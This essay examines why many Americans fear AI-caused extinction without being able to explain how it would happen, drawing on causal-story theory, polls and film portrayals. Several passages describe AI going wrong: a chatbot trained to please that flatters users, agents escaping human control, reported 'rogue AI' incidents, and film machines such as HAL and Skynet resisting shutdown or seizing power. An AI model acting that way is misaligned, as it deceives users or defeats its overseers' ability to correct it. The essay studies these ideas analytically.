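# Public Worry About AI Without a Causal Story, and What It Does to Policy

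## What a causal story is and what worry looks like without one

Public worry about artificial intelligence (AI) ranges from lost jobs and faked videos to human extinction. Most people in the United States tell pollsters they are worried about AI, but far fewer can say how it would cause the harm they fear. This gap matters most for existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Someone who fears floods can describe how the last one happened, from the rain and the rising river to the levee that failed. Nobody has lived through an existential AI catastrophe, so anyone explaining how one could happen has to reason it out or borrow someone else's account.

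A causal story is an account of what causes a harm, through which steps, who is responsible and where someone could stop it. A policy's lever is the point in that chain where the policy acts. For floods, one lever is the levee and another is a ban on building in the valley. Mechanism-free worry is a person's concern about a harm for which they cannot give even a rough causal story. Such worry can still be right, as it is for the many people who fear asbestos but could not say what the fibres do to a lung.

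### Stone's four types

The term "causal story" comes from the study of policy. Political scientist Deborah Stone's 1989 article *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* describes how people turn a misfortune into a problem that government ought to solve. Stone sorted causal stories into four types, and asking whether anyone acted on purpose and whether anyone wanted the result helps to tell them apart. The Maricopa Community Colleges textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* illustrates the types with the cases in the third column below. The AI cases are invented.

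| Type | The cause, on this story | Textbook case | AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Fate or luck, and nobody's fault | Hurricanes and floods | Lightning knocks out a data centre and, with it, the AI system that sends out a city's ambulances |
| Intentional | Someone who knowingly did harm | Cigarette makers who kept selling after they had seen the evidence | A fraudster clones a voice to empty a pensioner's bank account |
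| Mechanical | A thing with no will of its own, or an official following a rule to the letter, carrying out what other people designed | The flaw that officials blamed for the slow correction of Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018 | A benefits office's software turns down every claim that fits a pattern, as its designers intended |
| Inadvertent | A well-meant act with an unwanted effect | A US school law meant to close achievement gaps, which led to "teaching to the test" | A company trains a chatbot to please its users, and the chatbot ends up flattering them |

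People fight over the type of causal story because it affects which remedy seems right. Every harm has a long line of causes. According to *Advocates' Use of Science*, a set of MIT course notes on Stone's article, Stone argued that people choose which causes to address, and that each choice places responsibility and the burden of reform differently. In the case of the flattering chatbot, if the company did not foresee the flattery, the obvious remedy is better testing. If its managers read an internal warning and released the chatbot anyway, the story becomes an intentional one, and people will want fines or a court case.

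The boundaries between the types are fuzzy, and AI blurs them further because an AI agent (a system that takes actions towards a goal on its own) is designed by people but can look like a culprit. *The Hermon Moment* (2026), a paper on how people narrate the behaviour of AI, follows one incident from the records to the press. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had to examine more than 70,000 messages and files and roughly 1,300 long transcripts. No person could read all that, so the investigators handed substantial parts of the analysis to AI systems. The news site The Decoder then told an intentional story about "OpenAI's rogue AI collective", with machines as the villains and episodes of recruitment and sacrifice. An engineer could use the same records to tell an inadvertent story, in which people built agents to get work done and got behaviour they had not wanted.

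It is less certain whether the story then determines the remedy. Conis and Hoenicke (2021), in *Measles, Media and Memory*, applied Stone's types to 309 articles about measles from two California newspapers. Just after the vaccine arrived in 1963, reporters treated the disease as an accident of nature. Later they blamed inadvertent causes, namely parents who did not know better and officials who cut budgets. By 2015 they were blaming people who deliberately spread or believed misinformation. Stone had associated intentional stories with conservatives, yet over the same decades the federal government did more to oversee and provide vaccines, and states gave local authorities more power to require them. Vaccine requirements fit a story about wilful parents, but more federal provision fits it rather badly.

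The link is easier to see among ordinary people. In *One Health in the public mind*, Shanahan, Han and colleagues (2026) asked residents of eastern Australia to say in their own words why viruses were spilling over from animals to humans more often, whom they trusted to manage the problem and what should be done. People who blamed the environment, alone or together with human activity, mostly proposed environmental remedies such as protecting forests. People who blamed humans, or humans and animals, leaned towards rules on border control, biosecurity and food standards. Both groups tended to name government and scientists as the people to manage the problem, but wanted different things from them. The survey cannot show whether beliefs about the cause came before preferences about the remedy, since someone who already favours border controls may pick a cause to match.

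AI campaigners pair causes with remedies in the same way. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects a superhuman AI with the wrong goals to wipe out humanity, and it wants an internationally coordinated halt or strict limits. The investor Marc Andreessen sees stagnation as the danger and opposes regulation. The Distributed AI Research Institute focuses on the harm AI already does to marginalised communities and defends their right to refuse AI. One text per camp is a small sample, but it is enough to show that "do something about AI" has no content until someone says what the problem is.

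### The stories specialists tell

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, from a research group that studies the future of AI, sets out ten lines of reasoning step by step, each with counterarguments. The best known concerns capable agents with the wrong goals:

1. People build AI systems that pursue goals on their own.
2. Nobody works out how to give those systems goals that are compatible with human welfare.
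3. Developers build or select the systems for competence, and competence brings power.
4. AI systems end up in charge of the future and steer it somewhere people would not choose.

This is a story of loss of control, which means AI systems acting against human wishes in ways people can no longer correct. Critics can dispute each step. AI may not tend towards goals that are bad for people, and the more competent party does not always win, because power also comes from sources other than competence. AI Impacts adds that the argument seems to apply to corporations too, so anyone who makes it needs to explain why corporations are not an existential risk.

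Misuse, meaning people deliberately using AI to do harm, does not require a machine with goals of its own. In this story, AI speeds up the development of other technologies that could threaten humanity, such as engineered diseases, and puts them within reach of more people, and then somebody uses one. AI Impacts questions the last step because developing a catastrophic technology does not make its use highly likely. It also doubts that anything deadly enough to cause extinction is feasible soon.

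Competition can lead rivals to a harmful outcome that none of them wanted, even when they all mean well. This happened with nuclear weapons in the twentieth century, when the best strategy for each side was risky for all. AI Impacts makes this argument about contests in general and notes that AI might intensify them, though the direction of its effect is unclear. For AI companies, the story would be that a firm that spends six extra months on testing loses customers to a firm that does not, so every firm cuts its testing, including those whose managers would rather wait.

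Each story suggests a different policy. A government worried about wrong goals would regulate training and testing before release. One worried about misuse would restrict access to the most capable models and to dangerous laboratory supplies. One worried about haste would have to bind all the competitors at once, because a rule for one firm would let its rivals take the lead. The stories can also combine, since haste is one reason a company might release an agent whose goals it has not checked.

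### Two people, one answer

Suppose a pollster asks two people how concerned they are that AI could threaten human survival, and both choose "very concerned". The pollster then asks how that might happen. David says it would be like *The Terminator*. Maria says companies are racing to release agents whose goals they cannot check, and an agent with access to money and computers could become hard to switch off. She would make every company pass an outside test before releasing an agent.

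A poll that stops at the first question records Maria and David the same way. It shows how strongly they say they worry, but this is prompted concern, because the pollster raised the danger. It doesn't show that Maria can describe the steps leading to harm, who is responsible and where someone could intervene, or that David has offered none of these. If the next question asks whether government should regulate AI, both may say yes. If a law only required labels on AI-made pictures, Maria would be annoyed, but David might think it was enough.

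One answer is not enough to judge David fairly. In the film's back story, a military puts a computer network in charge of its weapons, and the network attacks people. If pressed a little, David may describe those steps, in which case he does have a causal story, good or bad. Or he may remember only a metal skeleton. Maria may be repeating claims that she heard on a podcast and could not defend. A careful interviewer would ask both of them what happens next in the chain of events and what could interrupt it.

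Surveys with open questions can also miss worry that lacks a causal story. Shanahan and colleagues surveyed 3,974 people but based their main analysis on 1,549, after dropping "I don't know" answers, nonsense, and every response that lacked a cause, someone to fix the problem, or a remedy. That was sensible for studying how those parts fit together, but the discarded answers would be the main data for a study of worry without a causal story.

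### Missing, wrong and vague mechanisms

People who cannot explain a danger well fail in different ways. If David remembers only the skeleton, he has no mechanism. Someone who thinks AI will kill people by sending signals into their brains through phone masts has a wrong mechanism. Someone who says "it'll get out of hand" has a vague one, because the phrase describes a kind of event but not what would cause it.

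*False Narratives and Political Mobilization* (2022), a work of formal theory, offers an exact way to distinguish a missing causal story from a wrong one. In its model, a public outcome *y* has one true cause, the policy that a government adopts. People can also see which social groups hold power. The candidate causes are numbered 0 for the policy and 1 to *n* for the groups, and a narrative is the set *S* of candidates to which someone attributes the outcome. The true narrative is *S* = {0}. A "tribal" narrative contains groups but not the policy. People who hold a narrative look at *p*(*y* | *x<sub>S</sub>*), the probability of the outcome given the causes in the set, and treat that correlation as causation. This helps explain how a wrong story can persist despite the evidence. If one group tends to bring in the harmful policy whenever it holds power, blaming the group will fit the record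 quite well.

The model also includes the empty set, which represents the "denialist" narrative that policy has no consequences. That is a definite belief, and David does not hold it. He has no causal story, and he may well hope that some policy will help. Giving him a story is probably easier than replacing a wrong one, though only experiments can settle that.

Specialists can be vague too. One of the ten arguments on the AI Impacts list is, in full, that AI will have very large impacts and that large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks. The list's counterargument is that the world's continued electricity production also has enormous effects, but nobody treats electricity producers as an existential risk for that reason.

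An engineer can give a causal story without understanding what goes on inside an AI system. Developers make these systems by adjusting them repeatedly until they behave as desired, and do not understand the mechanisms that result. AI Impacts includes a causal story that starts from this ignorance, in which systems that nobody understands are more likely to do unwanted things, and the consequences may be catastrophic if the systems are powerful.

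### Predicting the result without the moves

A causal story also does not need to specify every step. Critics sometimes ask people who fear AI to say exactly how it would kill everyone, and treat a poor answer as a point against them. The usual reply, which the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky helped popularize, is an analogy to chess. An amateur playing a top chess program cannot say which moves will beat him, because if he could, he would play as well as the program. He can still be almost certain that he will lose.

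The reply is sound as far as it goes. In chess, a player's expected score can be calculated from the Elo ratings of the two players, without knowing any of the moves. A player rated *D* points above an opponent can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>) per game, with a win worth one point and a draw half a point. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives about 0.99.

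The forecast still depends on three conditions. The program must be stronger than the amateur, and a long record of past games shows that it is. Its aim must be opposed to his, which the rules of chess guarantee. And strength must decide the game, which it does only because the amateur cannot get help, move twice or switch the program off. If the same program were coaching him against a third player, its strength would be a reason to expect him to win. So the forecast rests on the causal claim that a stronger player with opposed aims will keep finding moves that leave the weaker one worse off.

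With AI, people dispute every one of those conditions, and there is no record of past contests between humanity and a superior machine. The "second species" argument on the AI Impacts list resembles the chess argument. It holds that humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, so a newcomer with abilities superior to humans' would dominate humans. The list objects that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly dominated them, and that powerful countries mostly do not wipe out weak ones. A defender can answer these objections without predicting any particular action by the machine, but the answer has to address strength, aims and what strength can achieve.

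The chess argument therefore helps only some worried people. If David says "it'll be cleverer than us and it won't want what we want", he has given a short causal story, with a claim about AI's strength and a claim about its aims. His story also suggests two policies, since a government could limit AI's strength or pay for research on its aims. If he says only that something terrible is coming, the chess argument doesn't help him, because he hasn't said who the opponent is.

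### What would show that such worry is brittle or misdirected

Support for a policy is brittle if it falls away under a counterargument, a party signal, a change of wording or the passing of time. To show that a missing causal story makes support brittle, a researcher would ask people how the harm would happen, then apply one of those pressures and compare how their support changes. A drop among people like David proves little unless support holds up better among people like Maria. Even then, the difference could have another cause, because someone who can list steps probably also follows the news more closely. A researcher could test this better by giving a causal story to a randomly chosen half of the sample and checking whether their support lasts longer. The result could easily go the other way, because an opponent has nothing to refute when a person offers no steps.

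A misdirected demand is a demand for a policy that does not act on the harm behind it. For example, someone who fears losing control of AI agents might ask for labels on AI-made pictures, which address deception. To find such demands, a researcher has to ask the same person which harm they fear and which policy they want. The question about harm should come first, because people can borrow a causal story from a list of policies. Someone then has to judge whether the policy would act on the harm, and specialists will dispute some of those judgements.

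Misdirection would also have to be more common among people with no causal story than among people with one, which is far from certain. About three quarters of the Australians whose answers Shanahan and colleagues analysed had a causal story about spillovers that left out the environment. The researchers expect this omission to make them less likely to prioritise habitat protection, one of the main ways to prevent spillovers. People with no causal story, meanwhile, can still support a relevant policy. A slowdown in the development of the most capable AI systems, if governments could enforce it, would bear on wrong goals, misuse and haste together, and a person could support it without being able to tell the three apart.

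## What surveys show about how many people worry and how many can say why

### When the pollster names the danger

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, found that 73% of US adults said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The poll followed a run of public warnings about rogue AI agents, so the subject was in the news when people answered.

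Quinnipiac came a little closer to asking for a causal story when it asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing the harm. 52% chose humans and 33% chose the agents, while 12% had no opinion and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm. The choice is roughly between misuse and loss of control. But the answers show only which fear is larger, not how strong it is, since someone terrified of both has to pick one, as does someone mildly uneasy about one. Neither option covers the story in which competing companies cut their testing and nobody intends any harm. A person can also pick "humans" without any idea of what those humans would do.

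People agreed much more about what should happen. When asked about guardrails for AI, 91% thought it important for the United States to set them up, and 74% thought it very important. By 86% to 9%, people supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none. Quinnipiac also offered four options for what US companies should do about the pace of development, and 47% chose slowing down, while 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

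If 86% of adults support safety standards and only 73% are concerned about human survival, then at least 13% of adults support the standards without that concern. That is about half of those who did not express it. Some support for safety standards must therefore come from other worries or from distrust of the companies.

It is harder to say whether fear for human survival grew during 2026. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the March poll of the same name, surveyed 1,397 adults but reports concern only about AI in general, which includes deepfakes, jobs and electricity bills as well as extinction. It found 80% concerned and 38% very concerned. The September poll also found 38% very concerned, but the match is a coincidence because the two polls asked different questions. The share of adults who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day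 lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. It was 53% in September, a difference well inside the March poll's margin of error of 3.3 points.

Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 27% thought the pace about right and 8% too slow. Other pollsters found similar majorities with different wordings. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% said "too quickly" in February, and 71% said "too fast" in a YouGov (2026) poll in May. Pew also offered "not sure", which 16% chose, and only 21% called the pace right or too slow, compared with 35% in the October poll. The extra option probably drew people who would otherwise have said the pace was fine, though opinion may also have changed in the eight months between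 the two polls.

About eight in ten adults in the October poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver the reporters interviewed, talked about both dangers. On jobs, he said, "I can just see a train of self-driving trucks 24/7", loading and unloading along the interstate. He could say what would cause the harm, how it would happen, and that it would happen to him. On AI harming humanity, he mentioned *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and added that he didn't know where it would land. A few lines in a news story are not a fair test of what he knows, but they show that the same person can have a clear mechanism in mind for one AI danger and hardly any for another. A single survey question about concern cannot pick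 up that difference.

### When people have to think of it themselves

Unprompted concern is much lower. Since December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory, a group with a long interest in public awareness of AI risk, has asked Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within the next 100 years. Anyone who lists AI counts as aware of the risk. "Robots" and "computers" count too, but "technology" does not. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the whole series:

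| Survey | Share naming AI among three causes of extinction |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| 2026 (latest) | 34% |

The sample is small, at 300 people, and comes from Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to answer surveys. If every round had 300 respondents, the 34% has a margin of error of about five points either way, and the latest rise of ten points has a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 17 points. That rise is unlikely to be only chance, but the rise from 12% to 15% easily could be. These margins assume a random sample, and Prolific's paid volunteers are not a random sample.

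The series' author does not consider the 34% very meaningful on its own, because some participants did not take the questions seriously and some contradicted themselves. The author trusts the increase more, and suspects that faster AI progress and a summer of news about rogue AI caused it. Trusting the increase more than the figure itself seems right, since a crude method can still detect a change if its faults stay the same from year to year.

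The question is an imprecise measure of awareness, though. It counts someone who types "robots" because of a film as aware, but not someone who has read three books on AI risk and thinks nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid are all more likely.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 British adults nearly the same question in the summer of 2024 and weighted the answers to match the population. It used a language model to sort the answers and checked the sorting by hand. Climate change came first, at 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%) and cosmic events such as asteroids (25%). AI got 9%, about the same as natural disasters. British answers from 2024 are weak evidence about Americans in 2026, but the survey is larger and more careful than the American series, and it can be compared with a 2023 YouGov poll that let British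 respondents pick up to three causes from a list. About 17% picked AI.

### Why the two kinds of question give such different numbers

People answering an open question can only report what comes to mind. Rethink Priorities suggests that many people never think of extinction by AI on their own but find it plausible when they see it on a list. It also suggests that some people do think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, and that seeing it on a list makes it feel like an acceptable answer. If so, open questions miss some people who are already worried. The totals alone can't show how many people already had the worry and how many had it only after a pollster raised it.

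The limit of three answers also affects how often people name AI, because they may use their answers on threats such as nuclear war and climate change, which have had decades of publicity. Rethink Priorities noticed that voters for Reform, a right-wing British party, seemed the most likely to name AI, although the party's manifesto hadn't mentioned it. One possible reason is that these voters seldom named climate change, which left room for another answer. If that's correct, part of the apparent concern about AI reflects a lack of concern about other threats.

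The British comparison also shows that open questions do not lower every issue's share. A larger share of respondents named climate change when they had to think of it themselves (58%) than picked it from YouGov's list (38%), partly because nearly all of Rethink Priorities' respondents gave three answers, while YouGov's seem to have picked about two. The extra answers should have raised AI's share too, but it was still lower in the open question (9%) than on the list (17%), which makes the difference more telling than it first appears.

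Most importantly, the questions measure different things. Quinnipiac measured how strongly people feel about one danger, and the Existential Risk Observatory measured whether people rank that danger in their top three. A woman who is very concerned about AI, but slightly more concerned about war, disease and the climate, counts toward Quinnipiac's 73% but not the Observatory's 34%, without contradicting herself. Neither number is the true level of worry. Quinnipiac's prompted figure better indicates how people might respond if a campaign drew their attention to the danger, while the Observatory's unprompted figure is closer to salience, meaning how important the issue is to them compared with others.

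Asking for a probability doesn't avoid the problem. Discussing its previous survey, the Existential Risk Observatory reported that many participants gave a number, sometimes a high one, even if they did not see AI as an existential risk.

### What people say when a survey asks why

The largest collection of reasons comes from *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), by the polling company Civiqs. Two thirds of Americans did not trust AI to be safe, and Civiqs asked people to write down how they thought it was unsafe. It received 4,565 answers between April and August 2025, sorted them with the help of AI, and put each person under the concern they expressed most strongly. Mistakes and misinformation came first (21%), followed by malicious use (14%), lack of control and regulation (12%), loss of critical thinking (11%) and jobs (9%). What Civiqs labels as AI becoming autonomous, or the "Terminator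 scenario", had 8%, the same share as deepfakes and identity fraud.

Civiqs sorted the answers by the harm and did not count causal steps. The answers it quotes can still be held up against the definition of a causal story:

| Answer | What causal content it has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| "AI has given me incorrect information on several occasions" | None. It names a harm, from experience | Why it happens and what it leads to |
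| "We will lose the ability to tell if something is real or AI" | None. It names a harm | Who makes the fakes, and what follows |
| Without proper regulation, AI could "create major problems down the road" | A remedy | The problems, and how they come about |
| "Companies are moving too fast to chase profit with AI" and neglecting safety features | A culprit, a motive and one step | The harm |
| AI is getting better at complex tasks, which may unsettle the labour market and lead to unrest | Two steps, from ability to job losses to unrest | Who is responsible and where to intervene |
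| People are building a superintelligence they will soon be unable to control, and it may "get rid of us" | Two steps, from building it to losing control to elimination | Why control fails, and why the machine would want this |
| AI is already trying to remove its limits, and "Terminator did not end well for the humans" | One step, then the end of a film | Everything between the two |

These quotations don't show what share of Americans has a causal story, because Civiqs chose them to illustrate its themes. They do count against the idea that people who fear rogue AI have the least developed reasons. The answer about superintelligence has more steps than the one about wrong information, even though the respondent has actually encountered wrong information. Many of the 12% who mentioned control and regulation seem to have named the lack of a policy as the danger itself, so they may know which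 policy they want without being able to say what it would prevent.

Like the spillover survey in Australia, Civiqs excluded some of the answers that matter most here. It left out a small group of people who did not think AI was unsafe or who expressed confusion or uncertainty.

The order changes when the survey supplies the reasons. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked people to rate reasons for not developing it. Its report, *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, shows the most support for reasons involving extinction, enfeeblement (people losing the ability to manage without AI) and the concentration of power. Another study suggests that a list doesn't always push extinction to the top. For *What’s scaring people about AI?*, a study for the research site Clearer Thinking, Travis M. described 16 concerns to 403 people in October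 2025 and asked them to rate each from 0 to 4. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. Superintelligence ranked thirteenth, although most of the concerns below the top three scored so close together that their exact rank means little.

Participants in the Clearer Thinking study were no more worried about superintelligence than about scams, even though they had just read a causal story in which a machine with the goal of making as much money as possible tries to take over every resource and prevent anyone from stopping it. The most likely reason for the difference between the two surveys is that the Institute asked about advanced AI, which does not yet exist in the form it has in mind, while Clearer Thinking asked about AI as a whole, and AI scams are already happening. Clearer Thinking's participants were also no more concerned about AI in general after reading all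 16 descriptions than before. All of this concern was prompted, however, so it shows which dangers people recognise rather than which reasons they would have come up with themselves.

Surveys have also asked people why they don't worry. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In an early survey, 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a follow-up that asked a new sample to explain their answers. Among those who disagreed, 36% said other problems mattered more, 23.4% said AI would not cause extinction, and 21.6% said it was not a threat yet.

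Much smaller shares disputed a particular step in how AI might cause harm. Of those who disagreed, 8.8% said that AI would stay under human control, 5% said that it was not capable of causing harm, usually because it has no feelings or consciousness, and two people said that it has no body. Together, these replies came from at most about 14% of those who disagreed. One person could not see why nobody would just shut off the computer, which is a causal objection and a reasonable one to put to anybody who predicts a loss of control. Another wrote "It's not nuclear war bad", which ranks AI against another danger but does not dispute how AI could cause harm.

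Rethink Priorities did not formally code the replies of people who agreed with the statement. It found them less informative, because many repeated that AI was risky and should be taken seriously. The question invited such replies, so they don't prove that worried people have no mechanism in mind. Someone who disagrees with a statement backed by experts feels a need to explain why, while someone who agrees can feel that no further explanation is needed. Most of those who disagreed didn't offer a mechanism either.

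### AI researchers give short answers too

If anyone can explain how AI could cause harm, AI researchers should be able to. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey in which 4,260 people who had written papers on AI were asked what one thing worried them most about it. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%), while 3.4% named existential risk.

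O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in the media and in policy, and as a sign that researchers regard AI as a fairly normal technology. But the 3.4% is a narrow count, because coders put worries about alignment and control, meaning whether AI follows human values and stays under human direction, in a separate category (4.0%) and disempowerment in another (1.0%). The three categories total at most 8.4%, since coders could give one answer several labels. The survey also dates from June and July 2024, which is a long time ago in AI, and 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations rather than in companies or government.

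In a 2023 survey that instead asked AI researchers for probabilities, the median for human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for forecasts treats them as if they had special access to the future and hides how varied their views are. The two results are compatible, though, because a researcher who puts extinction at 5% and thinks misuse is certain may well write "misuse". That answer is still a little odd, since a 5% chance of everyone dying would seem to outrank most other worries. Perhaps some researchers give such a number when asked but, much like the public, don't otherwise worry about it.

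One of the researchers wrote "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction". That names a harm but none of the steps leading to it, as a member of the public might. This researcher may have been able to explain the steps in detail, but they were asked what worried them, not how it would happen. So a short survey answer, whether from a researcher or a member of the public, is weak evidence that the writer has no causal story.

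### Whether worried people can trace a mechanism

None of these surveys measured how many people can explain how AI would cause the harm they fear. They show that most Americans worry when a pollster names the danger, and that about a third of a small sample name AI when asked to list causes of extinction. It is plausible that far fewer could explain how the harm would happen, but the evidence is indirect. Fewer people express concern when they aren't prompted, few bring up autonomous AI when asked for reasons, and many of the reasons people give lack detail.

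Self-rated knowledge doesn't show how many people can say why they worry about AI, but many people worry without thinking they understand it. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of people who said they knew hardly anything about AI were concerned about it, compared with 79% of those who said they knew a great deal. In the first group, 31% were very concerned, compared with 50% in the second. Clearer Thinking found no relation between self-rated knowledge and concern, but only one of its 403 participants claimed to know nothing about AI.

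People who think they understand AI may be wrong. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises research by the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil, who found that people overrate how well they understand everyday things such as bicycles and zips. Their confidence falls sharply when they have to explain in detail how these things work. If people misjudge their understanding of a zip, their own assessment of how well they understand AI is not very reliable, whether they dismiss the danger or fear it.

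The reasons people give after stating a worry may also not be what caused it. Suppose a woman has an uneasy feeling about AI from years of headlines and tells a pollster she is very concerned. When the pollster asks why, she has to justify an answer she has already given, so she says whatever comes to mind, perhaps last week's story about a cloned voice. She is sincere, but that story did not cause her worry, and next month she may give a different reason. A pollster could check for this by asking some people for their reasons before they rate their concern, or by asking the same people again later to see whether their reasons had changed while their worry stayed the same.

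Some surveys have tested what people know about AI, but not whether they can explain how it might cause harm. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 Americans about AI's tendency to make things up, and about three quarters knew that a definite answer from an AI can still be wrong. In the same survey, 69.5% expected AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended consequences, while 41.5% agreed that generative AI can only do what humans tell it to do and about a third disagreed. That last question relates to one step in the explanation of how humans could lose control of AI, since a person who believes this of all AI would find it hard to accept that a machine could act against human wishes. The answers don't show whether anyone can connect the steps.

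*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) is the nearest attempt from 2026, but it questioned language models rather than people. It asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe and then for its most likely primary cause, with a choice of malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AI. A pollster could ask the public the same questions, but the options come with descriptions and examples, so the answers would show which mechanism people recognise, not whether they had one of their own. The study of a public event at Harvard did survey people. Its extinction question asked for a probability, and the audience, who had chosen to come to a talk on the subject, put the chance at about 50% on average before the event.

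For a proper test, researchers would ask a large sample the careful interviewer's question, "What happens next?", and would then need a way to sort the replies. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), written to answer the "but how?" that keeps coming up in debates on AI policy, might provide one. It sorts scenarios into five pathways, according to whether a state, another institution, an individual, the AI itself or nobody intended to kill all or almost all humans. This scheme covers competing companies that cause a disaster unintentionally, which Quinnipiac's choice between humans and agents does not.

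The same people would also have to explain how a nuclear war or a pandemic could wipe out humanity, and how AI could take jobs. Perhaps most of them can't get past the second step in any of these explanations, in which case their worry about AI is no emptier than their worries about other catastrophes. If they can explain nuclear war and job losses but not how AI could wipe out humanity, as seemed true of the truck driver, then that fear needs a separate explanation.

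## How films shape the picture of dangerous AI

The usual explanation for public fear of AI is that people got it from films. Paul Scharre, a former US soldier who writes about autonomous weapons, has wondered how the debate on those weapons would differ if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films (quoted by the Estonian defence think tank ICDS, 2018).

This explanation combines three claims: films supply the image people have in mind when they think about AI, they make people more afraid, and they change which policies people want. Any of these could be true without the others. Someone might picture a metal skeleton on hearing "AI" without feeling afraid, or might leave the cinema frightened and still want the government to leave AI companies alone.

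### The story films usually tell

In the standard film plot about AI, a machine becomes conscious, decides it hates people and attacks them. The media scholar Luke Goode describes this plot as a struggle between master and slave, in which AI either serves people or makes them its servants. Pintér (2026) cites his description in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of English-language research.

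In the standard film plot, a machine becomes conscious and hates people, but in specialists' accounts of loss of control, a capable system with the wrong goal would be enough, even if it felt nothing. Someone who thinks the danger starts with consciousness has little reason to worry while machines seem to have no feelings, and some of the people who rejected the extinction statement in Rethink Priorities' survey gave roughly that reason. The film plot also leaves out misuse and companies that cut their testing because their rivals have.

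The films themselves are often closer to the specialists than this summary of them is:

| Film | What the machine does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | HAL, a spaceship's computer, kills all but one of the crew | The crew plan to disconnect it, and it judges the mission too important to risk |
| *WarGames* (1983) | A military computer nearly launches US nuclear missiles | A teenager has started a war game with it, and it is trying to win |
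| *Terminator 2* (1991) | Skynet, which controls US weapons, starts a nuclear war | It becomes self-aware, and its operators try to switch it off |
| *I, Robot* (2004) | A central computer uses robots to seize power | It concludes that it has to protect people from themselves |

HAL and Skynet resist being switched off, the computer in *WarGames* pursues a goal nobody should have given it, and the one in *I, Robot* interprets its instructions in a way its makers did not foresee. AI-risk researchers worry about all three behaviors. None of these machines starts out simply hating people. A viewer could come away with a fair causal story, but would have to remember the plots and not just an image such as HAL's red eye.

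Fiction also offers many other kinds of AI. In *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) analysed 115 fictional AI systems with the help of critics and writers, and identified four types: human-like characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles, and infrastructure. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said one of Hollywood's two main AI stories was "the Pinocchio story", and gave the android Data from *Star Trek* as the example. If films do frighten people, it is because people remember the menacing machines better than the friendly ones, or see more of them.

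### Three ways a film could change beliefs

Communication researchers use the term cultivation for the way people who see the same portrayal hundreds of times gradually come to expect the real world to resemble it. If films work this way, people who watch more science fiction should be more afraid of AI, as long as most of the AI they see in it is menacing.

Films may also shape views of AI by supplying examples. People tend to judge a question by whatever comes to mind first, and things they have seen recently or often come to mind easily. If films have this effect, reminding people of one just before asking about AI should change their answers.

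The third possibility is that people remember fiction somewhat as if they had lived through it. On the politics site Good Authority, political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter credit Daniel and Musgrave with the idea that films and novels give people "synthetic experiences" that train them to think differently. This would matter most for dangers nobody has experienced, such as an AI catastrophe. If the idea is right, deep immersion in a story should have an effect where a passing reference does not.

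### Films as a source of images

In a March 2020 survey of 1,936 Americans, 11% mentioned science fiction when asked what first came to mind when they thought about AI (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022, *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*). Only 35 people, under 2% of the sample, named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Many more, 48%, used general words about technology, most often "robots". Some of them were presumably picturing robots from films, so the 11% figure probably understates how many people thought of science fiction. The odds of mentioning science fiction rose by about a third with each step up in how often people watched it, and fell by about a sixth with each step up in how often they followed technology news.

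In another American study, Nader and colleagues (2022) got the same 11% when they asked people to describe AI in one word. According to Pintér, some of them named R2-D2 or HAL. Participants thought most portrayals of AI were positive and negative at once, and 56.9% picked the television series *Black Mirror* as the most realistic. Both studies predate ChatGPT, so people asked today may well think of a chatbot first.

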